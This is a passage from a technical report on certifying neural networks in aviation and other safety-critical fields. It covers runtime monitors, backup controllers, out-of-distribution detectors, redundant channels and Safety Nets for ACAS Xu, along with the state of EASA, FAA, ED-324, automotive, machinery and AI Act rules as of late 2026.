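Here t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With t = 0.5 seconds, a = 4 m/s² and d = 20 metres, the highest permitted speed is 10.8 m/s. If the network commands 15 m/s, the truck drives at 10.8 m/s.

The truck's safety now depends on a short formula and three numbers. The manufacturer must show that the scanner detects every obstacle that matters, that the safety bag can always override the network, and that the brakes achieve 4 m/s². If an oily surface reduces braking to 1 m/s², a truck travelling at 10.8 m/s needs about 64 metres to stop, so the safety bag would let it hit an obstacle 20 metres away.

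### Switching to a backup controller

If a system has to keep acting after a command is blocked, a monitor can hand control to a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. The backup may be slower or less comfortable than the network, because it only has to be safe.

Suppose a camera network steers an aircraft along a taxiway whose edge is 10 metres from the centre line. A monitor checks the aircraft's position once a second by satellite navigation. If the aircraft has crossed a set switching line, the monitor switches control to a backup, which brings the aircraft to a straight stop. At worst, the aircraft drifts sideways at 1.5 metres per second, and the backup needs two seconds to end the drift. The aircraft can then move 1.5 metres past the switching line before the next check and another 3 metres while the backup takes effect. To keep the aircraft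 on the taxiway, the switching line can be at most 5.5 metres from the centre. If the engineers put it at 8 metres, the aircraft can end up 12.5 metres from the centre even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

The manufacturer must therefore prove that the backup can recover from every situation in which it might take over, including the worst one the network can create between two checks. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar rule to the advisory "clear of conflict". That advisory counts as safe only if some other advisory would still be safe one second later, allowing for the pilot's reaction time. No backup can help if two aircraft are already head-on at the same height and too close to manoeuvre.

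A backup that rarely runs can also break without anyone noticing. If its hardware fails at random once every 10,000 hours on average, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, it is broken about 5% of the time. Testing it every 10 hours reduces that to 0.05%.

### One error in 100, one miss in 100

Suppose a network errs in 1% of cases, and its monitor misses 1% of those errors. The system then makes an undetected error in 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ of cases, or one in 10,000.

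The multiplication works only if the 1% applies to the errors that this network makes. Suppose half of them occur in fog, where the monitor misses half of the errors because it uses a camera too. It still misses 1% of the rest:

```
0.01 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.00255
```

The rate is about 2.6 × 10⁻³, roughly 25 times the first figure. The team may have measured the 1% honestly, for example by inserting false runway positions into clear-weather flights and counting how many the monitor caught. But the network didn't make those errors. The manufacturer has to test the monitor and the network on the same failures, in the conditions where they occur.

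Such tests require many cases. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the network's errors, the manufacturer must test it on 299 errors, and it must catch them all. If the network is wrong once in 100 cases, collecting that many errors takes about 30,000 cases. Testing the network and monitor together to claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ also takes about 30,000 cases, without a failure. A monitor therefore saves no testing if testing is the only way to establish its quality. Engineers can test less when they can prove that the protecting part works, as they can with the truck's stopping formula.

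### Inputs the network was never trained on

Some monitors check the inputs instead of the outputs. This is easy for the helicopter weight estimator, because each of its measurements has a physical meaning and a known range. For camera images, a detector has to score how much each image differs from the training data and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

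*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) examines such detectors for a camera that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. With simple methods, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images often overlap considerably, so no threshold separates them. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 frames, it flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so more than 98% of its alarms are false. Pilots would soon ignore it or switch it off. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar frames.

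Monitors that estimate how uncertain the network is have the same problem. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues write that the most critical case is a network that is wrong but confident. They describe a benchmark in which every method tested did better than the network's ordinary confidence score, though none was best overall. The more cautious methods rejected more wrong answers but also more correct ones.

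Even a detector that flagged every unfamiliar image would miss some errors, because a network can also be wrong about familiar images. In the example of the faulty labelling rule for glare, the training data contains many images with glare, so the detector treats a new one as normal while the network confidently misses the runway. The manufacturer must therefore report how many of the network's errors the detector catches, as well as how many unfamiliar images it flags.

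It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar. The training data may include low sun and wet runways, but never both together. Valentin asks whether a detector should flag such a combination even if the network handles it well, and proposes a test that withholds some combinations from training for use in evaluation. Another of Valentin's tests is for "feature collapse", in which the network produces nearly the same internal values for an unfamiliar image as for a familiar one. A detector that relies on those values can't tell the two images apart. Neither test can cover every surprise. For example, withholding snow from training shows how the detector responds to snow, but it may respond differently to volcanic ash.

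### Redundant channels and common causes

Avionics designers often protect against random hardware failures by running three copies of a unit and using the majority output. With three copies of the same network, this works if a memory chip corrupts one of them. It doesn't help if the error is in the network's original weights, because all three copies have those weights and give the same wrong answer.

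Three differently trained networks do better. If each errs in one case out of 100, and the errors are independent, at least two err together with probability

```
3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298      for p = 0.01
```

If three networks each have an error rate of 10⁻² and err independently, a majority vote fails at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose instead that a tenth of each network's errors come from a cause that affects all three. This shared cause alone produces a failure rate of 10⁻³, and the remaining errors raise the total to about 1.2 × 10⁻³. Adding a fourth or fifth network that is subject to the same cause can't bring the rate below 10⁻³.

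Several networks can fail together because of fog, a dirty lens, the same mislabelled images, a fault in a software library or a wrong requirement. Training them from different random starting weights removes none of these causes. Forsberg and colleagues propose several monitors, each with its own task, such as catching memory errors or inputs outside the training data. For landing in bad weather, they expect to need different types of sensor, because no single type can see through snow, fog and heavy rain. For each shared cause, the manufacturer has to show that at least one channel keeps working. A camera and a radio landing aid might meet that requirement in fog, but two cameras don't, even if they come from different suppliers.

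Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply without assuming that failures are independent. It applies when either channel alone can keep the system safe, and one is simple enough that it may have no faults at all:

```
P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel has a fault)
```

The simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, whatever situation the aircraft meets next, so the chance that it has one can be multiplied by the complex channel's failure rate. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor puts the chance of any fault in the simple channel at 1%, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻⁵. A camera monitor can't serve as the simple channel because it is known to miss some errors in fog. Its chance of having a fault is therefore 1, and the limit stays at 1 in 1,000.

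### Safety Nets for collision avoidance

Collision avoidance is unusual because engineers already have a table with the intended advisory for every state on its grid. Before the first flight, they can find every state on the grid where the network's advisory differs from the table's. A Safety Net stores these exceptions in a small lookup table. In flight, a check module searches the exceptions first. If it finds the current state, the unit gives the stored advisory, and otherwise it gives the network's.

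Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, explored this design for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. They fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed that the aircraft had lost their vertical separation. This left three inputs, the distance and the two angles, whose range they divided into 304,000 boxes. For each box, they tried to prove that the network could only give advisories consistent with the table. They first used a fast method based on bounds, then used slower exact solvers on the boxes it left undecided. If they couldn't prove this for a box, they put its table entries into the Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues report that the two selected network designs agreed with the table about 95% of the time, and that the exceptions took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes.

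Christensen and colleagues replaced the proofs with a comparison at every grid point, for simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They tested three activation functions, four depths from 2 to 7 hidden layers, five widths from 25 to 200 units per layer, and two ways of presenting the answers, and trained each combination five times. ReLU left fewer exceptions than LeakyReLU or GELU. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units. Larger ones were less consistent and used more memory. Networks also did better when they only had to pick the winning advisory instead of reproducing every score, which cut the typical number of exceptions in small networks by a factor of at least ten.

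| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Hidden layers and units per layer | 3 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 100 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

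Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table-only version of ACAS X needs, which makes the horizontal Safety Net about 860 times smaller and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. But the 4 GiB is for a much fuller system. An ordinary array storing a one-byte advisory for each grid point of the simplified systems would take up only about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one (one MiB is about a million bytes). It would give exactly the same advisories as the Safety Nets, use less memory and contain no network to certify.

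A more compact format would reduce the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB. Each exception would then take 17 bytes, mostly to record which state it belongs to, while the array takes one byte per state. The network would therefore save memory only if it got more than about 94% of the points right. This could be worthwhile for the full ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues estimate at 1.2 billion states for each combination that now has 53,792. Nobody has yet shown that small networks would reach 97% on a table of that size.

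### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues claim 100% correct outputs across the whole discretised input space. This claim is stronger than a test result because they checked every point. They train and test on the same data, which does no harm here because the network never receives a state outside the table's grid, though it would normally be a serious mistake. They argue that the error on new grid points is zero, which satisfies EASA's objective for a bound on generalisation.

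Real encounters fall between the grid points. With the original table, the unit takes a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding points, but the Safety Net rounds the encounter to the nearest one. In the horizontal system, neighbouring angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 21,000 feet, that moves the intruder up to about 1,650 feet to the side, more than three times the 500-foot horizontal threshold for a near mid-air collision. The shift shrinks as the aircraft approach each other, and the unit calculates a new advisory every second. But near a boundary between "turn left" and "turn right", the Safety Net can give a different advisory from the original table and still count as 100% correct. The boxes in the earlier study covered the space between the points, though only for one pair of speeds.

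Different rounding on the aircraft's processor could also produce a wrong advisory at a point that isn't among the exceptions, so engineers should repeat the comparison on that processor. The workstation's processor takes 46 microseconds to compute one vertical advisory, or about half an hour for all 36.5 million points. A processor 100 times slower would need about two days. The manufacturer must also show that the check module rounds every state correctly and always finds an exception when one exists.

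Even if a network matches the score table exactly, the table itself may be unsafe. Jeannin and colleagues checked the table of a development version of ACAS X for airliners, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They proved which advisories are safe in which situations, assuming the intruder keeps flying straight and the pilot reacts within a few seconds, and compared the results with the table. They found situations in which following the table could lead to a near collision, and reported them to the developers. Some may be harmless in practice, because the analysis rejects an advisory even if ACAS X would later strengthen or reverse it in time. A Safety Net built from that table would have copied its advisories in all of these situations, including any that are dangerous.

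In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested the 45 networks from the *Reluplex* study over whole encounters. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then worked backwards from every possible collision to see whether it could begin with the aircraft far apart. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that never turns. Even so, they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, failed to prevent a collision. The head-on constraint had been proved for these networks wherever it applied. A Safety Net would remove collisions caused by the compression, but not any caused by the table. It would also suit Bak and Tran's method because it already rounds its inputs.

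Supporters of Safety Nets answer that the table is the specification. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau et al., 2022) organises the argument for the ACAS Xu design as a safety case. If the unit agrees with the table everywhere, it meets its requirements, and the people who approved the table are responsible for whether those requirements are right. This division of work is reasonable, provided somebody does check the requirements. For the airliner version, the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares an updated version with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The comparison can show that the new logic is safer than the old, but not that it never fails. An authority may accept this because, as the International Federation of Airworthiness points out, ACAS X is officially a last resort. It only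 has to act after controllers and pilots have failed to keep the aircraft apart.

### Should a monitor lower the network's assurance level?

In conventional aircraft systems, a manufacturer can develop some parts less rigorously if a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail. It may develop one at level A and the other at a lower level, or both at level B. A manufacturer with a level A monitor would like to develop its network at a lower level on the same grounds, especially since there is no agreed way to develop a network at level A.

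The Safety Net is the best case for certifying a system whose network is sometimes wrong. Christensen and colleagues argue that even their worst network would remain certifiable, because the exceptions table corrects every error and a poor network only needs more memory. The truck's safety bag supports the same conclusion, since the stopping formula holds whatever the network commands.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA gives a network no credit or lower level for being part of a larger system, and the network must meet the full rigour of its assigned level. Where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects safety measures in addition to learning assurance. The FAA took a similar position on the network that recommends cruising altitudes, giving it no relief for being a sub-component. Both positions concern networks inside larger systems in general. Bezzecchi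 and colleagues report no separate rule for a network behind an independent monitor, so a manufacturer would have to negotiate how such a network is treated.

The caution is justified for monitors that miss some errors. If a monitor misses one error in 100, a network that errs ten times as often makes the aircraft ten times as dangerous, so careful development of the network still improves safety. A less careful team may also leave more faults that the monitor can't detect. Forsberg and colleagues expect the monitors to be extremely difficult to design, and conclude that only the most valuable uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems justify the effort.

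A complete proof makes the case for a lower level much better, but the program that compares a Safety Net with its table would then need the rigour that the manufacturer had hoped to avoid applying to the network. If that program skips one of the nine vertical networks, about four million points go unchecked, and the unit flies with whatever errors that network contains. The program is ordinary software, though, with a few hundred lines that a reviewer can read.

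## What do regulators accept, and what have they approved?

A manufacturer that monitors its network still needs an authority to accept the network itself. As of late 2026, the aviation authorities want networks used only where a failure would do limited harm. EASA will initially accept an application only if no part of the learned component needs level A or B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the FAA prefers to start with advisory functions at level D. Level C, the highest that EASA allows, covers failures that cause physical distress and possibly injuries. If an error by the runway network could destroy the aircraft, EASA wouldn't consider the application yet, unless something else on board prevented that outcome.

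EASA says it set the limit because the industry has little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted way to assure its most critical uses. It intends to revisit the limit as techniques improve.

### Europe starts with general rules

The 2024 concept paper, which sets out the learning assurance objectives, is guidance and is not binding by itself. While EASA is still writing its rules for AI, it handles early applications through special conditions and certification review items. A special condition adds a safety requirement for a feature that existing rules don't cover. A certification review item records an open question and how EASA and the applicant settle it. EASA can therefore require one applicant to meet an objective such as DM-07 without requiring it of everyone.

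EASA plans to introduce general rules in two steps. The first is the November 2025 proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, whose specifications apply to all parts of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will later extend it to reinforcement learning and generative AI. Networks would not be allowed to learn while in operation. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that developers would train them offline and release updates through a controlled, documented process.

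The second step will connect these specifications to the existing rules on aircraft design, flight operations, air traffic control and so on. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA may need to amend. EASA can adopt the specifications itself, but changes to the regulations also need an act of the European Commission. The timetable in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) has already slipped:

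| Document | Plan | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Consultation in late 2025, final decision in 2027 | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not yet answered them on 10 September |
| Second proposal | Consultation in early 2026, EASA's opinion to the Commission in 2026, law in 2027 | Still to come on 10 September 2026 |
| Concept paper, Issue 3 | Last paper under EASA's current AI roadmap | Proposed on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
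| Draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 | June 2026 | Still a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December |

AVweb reports where both proposals stood in September. EASA had published the first one ten months earlier and was still working on it. If the second takes as long, EASA will still be answering comments on it in the second half of 2027, leaving the Commission very little time to pass a law that year.

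EASA also sorts systems by how much authority they have, on a scale separate from the assurance level. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as assisting people, Level 2 systems as cooperating with them, and Level 3 systems as operating with little or no human intervention in real time. Even a Level 1 system's errors can be serious. Suppose the runway network marks the runway on the pilot's display and leaves the flying to her. She can see that the mark is wrong in clear weather but not in fog, so the same system may need a much stricter assurance level if the manufacturer wants pilots to use it in fog. EASA similarly warns in the paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

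The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand, are unsuitable for critical functions. It also wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system. Applied literally, keeping people as the sole decision-makers would rule out most Level 2 systems, and excluding black boxes from critical functions would probably rule out any camera network with a million weights. EASA's approach of adding safety measures where an explanation is incomplete is more practical, but it relies on tools such as monitors, which can miss important errors.

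Approvals may come long after the guidance for Level 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 at Level 2, or at Level 3 where a person can override the system. He gave 2050 for systems that nobody can override.

### The FAA starts with particular projects

The FAA met with industry in 2022 and 2023 to learn what early applicants needed, and published its AI roadmap in 2024. In the roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to use the existing certification process and depart from it only where it is clearly inadequate, but gives no detailed certification rules. When the process is inadequate, the FAA and the individual applicant use an "issue paper" to work out how to deal with the novel feature. The FAA also suggests gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights, where fewer people are at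 risk.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, goes further and recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. It also examines runtime assurance, in which a monitor can take control from the network, and contingency management, which plans what the aircraft does after something goes wrong. The report came out in June 2026 but covers work that ended in September 2024, so it is a poor guide to what the FAA accepts now. It also disagrees with the roadmap less than it appears to, because the roadmap relies on industry to write new standards.

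In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them. For a network that recommends cruising altitudes, they could lead to these questions:

- **Precision:** how closely do its recommendations match the correct ones in the data that developers used to build it?
- **Behaviour:** what does it recommend within its operational design domain, and what does it do outside it, for example at a weight the aircraft never has?
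- **Expected error:** how far off will its recommendations be on new flights?
- **Confidence:** how good is each recommendation, in statistical terms?
- **Sensitivity:** if the aircraft is 50 kg heavier, does the recommended altitude stay about the same or jump by 4,000 feet?
- **Data completeness:** do the data cover every combination of weight, temperature and wind that counts as valid?

All six concern the finished network or its data rather than the procedure the team followed, which is close to Kurd and Kelly's preference for product evidence. But the FAA uses "unintended behaviour" only for outputs outside the operational design domain. If the runway network reports a runway whenever there is glare, and glare is part of its domain, the fault counts as ordinary error and may not show up in the tests.

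### Why the draft standard stops at level C

A manufacturer that wants to sell in both Europe and the United States may have to satisfy EASA's and the FAA's objectives for machine learning separately. It doesn't have to do this for ordinary software, because both authorities accept DO-178C. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write an equivalent standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

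The first issue of the standard covers learned components in crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic control equipment. It applies only to supervised learning that ends before the component enters service. It excludes human factors and protection against attackers, which the committee is covering in separate reports. Developers must still do a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the assessment results in a level stricter than C or the equivalent for ground equipment. SAE International and EUROCAE say this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on what to require at levels A and B.

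The limits of testing support the same cut-off, although the committee doesn't give this as its reason. A fleet of 100 aircraft would need less than a year of failure-free operation to support a claim of meeting level C's failure rate, but almost a century for level B's. So operating experience can in principle show whether the process worked at level C, while at level B an authority would have to rely almost entirely on the process itself, on proof or on protection outside the network.

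The committee has had trouble finishing ED-324. A first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited further comments from August to mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, its working-group page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. That target may only mean "by the end of the year", since EUROCAE also gives 31 December 2020 for a report that the committee's slides date to 30 April 2021.

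Worked examples of how to apply the standard will come later still. The committee had planned them for the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now lists them for June 2027, together with supporting information and a report on reinforcement learning. The first applicants may therefore have the objectives for six months before they see examples of how to meet them.

Even after the standard is published, the FAA and EASA must each recognise it in their own guidance, and both have doubts. EASA worries that it will come too late for the European rules, and wants it to keep covering air traffic control equipment and to reflect experience from real certification projects. The FAA objects that it concentrates on how developers build a network instead of how the finished network performs, although the draft also relies on performance thresholds. If those thresholds don't satisfy the FAA, a manufacturer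 that follows the standard will still have to provide separate evidence on the six characteristics.

### Recommended Cruise Level

The clearest precedent is Recommended Cruise Level, a compact neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaced a conventional program that can calculate the best altitude but needs a lot of computing. The project deliberately used a low-criticality function (level D) so that Collins and the FAA could work out the new kinds of evidence with little risk to anyone.

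Collins's first submission, a white paper, described the network and its operating conditions, how the team had collected and selected the data, and the tools and settings used for training. The test results covered accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advisory function. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, meaning what evidence would show that the network met the airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which applies to several technical standard orders, each a minimum performance standard for one type of equipment.

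This agreement is an early step in certification. Before the function flies in service, Collins must produce the evidence for a particular unit, and the FAA must approve both the unit and its installation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agreement but no product approval, yet they conclude that the project shows new machine-learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". One of the three, Darren Cofer, works for Collins. The project does show that the FAA is willing to define acceptable evidence for a neural network, which had been uncertain.

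Level D also spared Collins the hardest problems, including finding a replacement for structural coverage, which DO-178C requires only at level C and above. A bad recommendation wastes fuel or prompts the pilot to ask for an unsuitable altitude, but the pilot or air traffic control can reject it. The network also uses flight data instead of camera images, which makes its valid inputs much easier to describe. A company that wants to certify a runway detector at level C can reuse the structure of Collins's submission but will need new arguments about completeness and about errors that the pilot can't see.

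### PilotEye and the first European approvals

The Swiss company Daedalean chose a harder first case, PilotEye, which it developed with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne. In a light aircraft, PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft and warn the pilot. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* describes a network that looks for airborne hazards "from birds to helicopters".

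Daedalean had helped EASA write the early guidance. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes two joint studies on how to assure such networks, one using a landing guidance system and the other a traffic detector. In an old roadmap, Daedalean says that it applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. The FAA issued an issue paper in April 2022, and EASA a certification review item. Certification then kept receding:

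- Daedalean's roadmap planned approval of traffic detection at level C for 2023.
- Warwick reported that the company expected it by early 2025.
- Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in 2025, expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine-learning systems by the end of that year.
- EASA's AI programme manager said that an AI-based traffic detection system could receive approval early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, which doesn't name the product.

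It is unclear whether PilotEye or any other system has since received approval. AVweb's September 2026 report from EASA's AI conference describes demonstrations and rules in progress but mentions no certified system. This is only weak evidence that none has been approved, because a short conference report could easily leave one out. Still, a manufacturer planning its own application shouldn't assume that EASA has already accepted a camera network at level C.

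Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA to first approve systems that warn pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway, and then traffic detection systems. A runway warning can be calculated from measurements such as speed and position, while a traffic detector has to work however the sky looks.

If the system misses an aircraft, the pilot is no worse off than without it, provided she still looks out as carefully as before. If she comes to rely on the warnings, each miss is more dangerous. The safety case therefore needs evidence about pilots as well as the network. EASA plans a continued safety assessment of such systems in service, which could show whether pilots' habits have changed.

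In its roadmap, Daedalean also planned to upgrade its landing guidance to level B in 2024, so that it could control the aircraft in an emergency landing. EASA's present limits would not yet allow that use.

Collision avoidance shows how much easier it is to approve conventional systems than neural networks. EASA lists a March 2025 Commission regulation as a result of its task to let aeroplanes with ACAS Xa fly in European airspace. ACAS Xa looks up its advisories in a table. The neural networks meant to replace such tables are still prototypes.

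### Cars

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if a car is unsafe. Neither system requires compliance with ISO/PAS 8800, the international document on AI safety in road vehicles, before a car can be sold. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among countries than a full standard.

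ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two earlier standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a corrupted memory chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector mistaking a white lorry for bright sky. Neural network errors are often of this second kind. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for data, training and operation, and calls for a safety argument much like the one in AMLAS. It sets no limit equivalent to aviation's ceiling at level C. Neural networks already help ordinary cars brake for pedestrians.

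The European Union has binding rules for fully automated vehicles. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and suggests one death in ten million hours of operation as a possible criterion. Showing this through test driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so the authority also has to examine the safety concept and the company's safety management.

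### Industrial control and machinery

Factories and chemical plants use IEC 61508 for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. The standard is voluntary, but customers and national authorities often expect it. Private certification bodies usually do the assessment. The standard grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Its 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence as a way to correct faults during operation and recommends against this use at SIL 2 and above.

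Later guidance on using AI in such systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), contains no requirements. It sorts technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it, and sorts uses by how much safety depends on the AI. In the port truck, the safety bag performs the safety function and the network only commands the speed. The network can still affect safety indirectly, because if it often drives too fast, the safety bag must act more often and has more chances to fail. If the network had to detect people and stop the truck, it would belong in the most demanding category. This classification encourages designers to keep learned components out of the safety function, which is the same strategy as using a monitor in an aircraft.

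The European Union is replacing its machinery directive with Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. But if a component uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a member state, has to assess it. A camera network that stops a saw when a hand comes near the blade could fall under this rule. The rule doesn't apply to the network if it only plans the cuts and a conventional light barrier stops the saw.

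The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether the term also covers one that evolved during training and whose weights the manufacturer fixed before delivery. On a narrow reading, the manufacturer of a fixed network could avoid the compulsory outside assessment. The broad reading would protect the saw's operator better, because a fixed network can contain the same hidden faults as one that is still learning.

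### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds general duties for "high-risk" systems, covering risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to a Council of the EU proposal to amend the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in electricity and water supply. The second applies to AI in certain products that other European laws already regulate, such as lifts.

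The Act applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly. Legislators must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write the rules for these sectors, and Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. The postponement therefore sets no new deadline for aircraft manufacturers, who still have to wait for EASA and the Commission.

| Sector | Instrument | Legal force | Who judges | Treatment of learning |
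|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, EU | 2024 concept paper; NPA 2025-07 | Guidance; proposed rules | EASA | Offline only; levels A and B excluded at first |
| Aircraft, US | 2024 roadmap; issue papers | Existing rules bind; an issue paper settles the evidence for a novel feature | FAA | First approvals for fixed networks only |
| Aircraft, both | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard | FAA or EASA, if they recognise it | Supervised and offline; up to level C |
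| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Manufacturer in the US; approval authority for the whole car in the EU | Evidence on data, training and operation |
| Industrial control | IEC 61508; ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Voluntary standard; guidance | Usually a private certification body | Depends on the technology and its role in safety |
| Machinery, EU | Regulation 2023/1230 | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Notified body, if self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function | Allowed within set bounds |
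| Other high-risk AI, EU | AI Act | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider or notified body, depending on the use | Allowed if the provider defines the changes in advance |

Regulators differ most in what they allow after approval. The machinery regulation lets a system keep learning, provided this doesn't make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This limit resembles Kurd and Kelly's fixed bounds, and a manufacturer can enforce it with a fence or a limiter that doesn't learn. Under the AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't require a new one, and the FDA's change plans for medical devices work similarly. EASA allows neither kind of change in flight. An aircraft that behaves unexpectedly has to keep flying until it lands, whereas a saw can usually stop.

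## Could a large general-purpose model be certified this way?

The neural networks that aviation authorities have considered so far each do one job, such as recommending a cruising altitude. A large language model can draft a contract, explain a rash or write a computer program, all with the same weights. If engineers connect it to software tools, it becomes an agent that can also run programs, send messages and use websites. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that these systems can do so many different things that they are hard to test in a controlled way.

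Certifying a small network requires a bounded operational design domain, safety constraints that engineers can write as checkable properties, test data that represent real use, an inference model that stays fixed, and a hazard analysis that can trace how a wrong output would cause harm. A general-purpose model can keep its weights fixed, but it fails the other four conditions unless someone restricts its use.

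### Drafting maintenance instructions

Suppose an airline wants a model to draft repair instructions for its mechanics. A mechanic reports a defect, the model writes the repair steps, and a licensed engineer must approve the draft before the repair begins. The model is an office tool, so the aircraft's certificate wouldn't cover it, but the authority that oversees the airline's maintenance could ask for the same kinds of evidence.

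The runway team could divide its domain into boxes by sun height, distance and other properties. Nobody has a similar list of properties for everything people might type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible requests of just 20 tokens. The airline can limit the possible requests by replacing free text with a form. If the mechanic picks one of 3 aircraft types, one of 400 tasks and one of 5 equipment fits, there are 6,000 possible requests, and a conventional program can reject anything else.

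But with so few requests, the airline could also have the model write all 6,000 drafts in advance. Engineers would need 3,000 hours to correct them, at half an hour each, and mechanics could then look up the approved instructions without using the model. A table could also replace the network in the simplified collision-avoidance systems, where it took up less memory than the Safety Net. The model is most useful when mechanics can describe a defect in their own words, but then the set of possible requests is no longer limited. As a compromise, the airline could let the model read free text but only choose among the 6,000 approved instructions. It might still choose the wrong instruction, but it couldn't give mechanics an unapproved one.

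If the model does write its own drafts, a conventional program can easily check some constraints. It can reject a draft that calls for a tightening torque of 45 newton metres where the maintenance manual has 25, or one that opens a hydraulic line before releasing the hydraulic pressure. Like the truck's safety bag, this program checks each output but proves nothing about the network. Such proofs are not yet feasible, because large language models have billions of weights, far more than any network in the 2026 verification competition, and the properties that matter concern the meaning of what they write.

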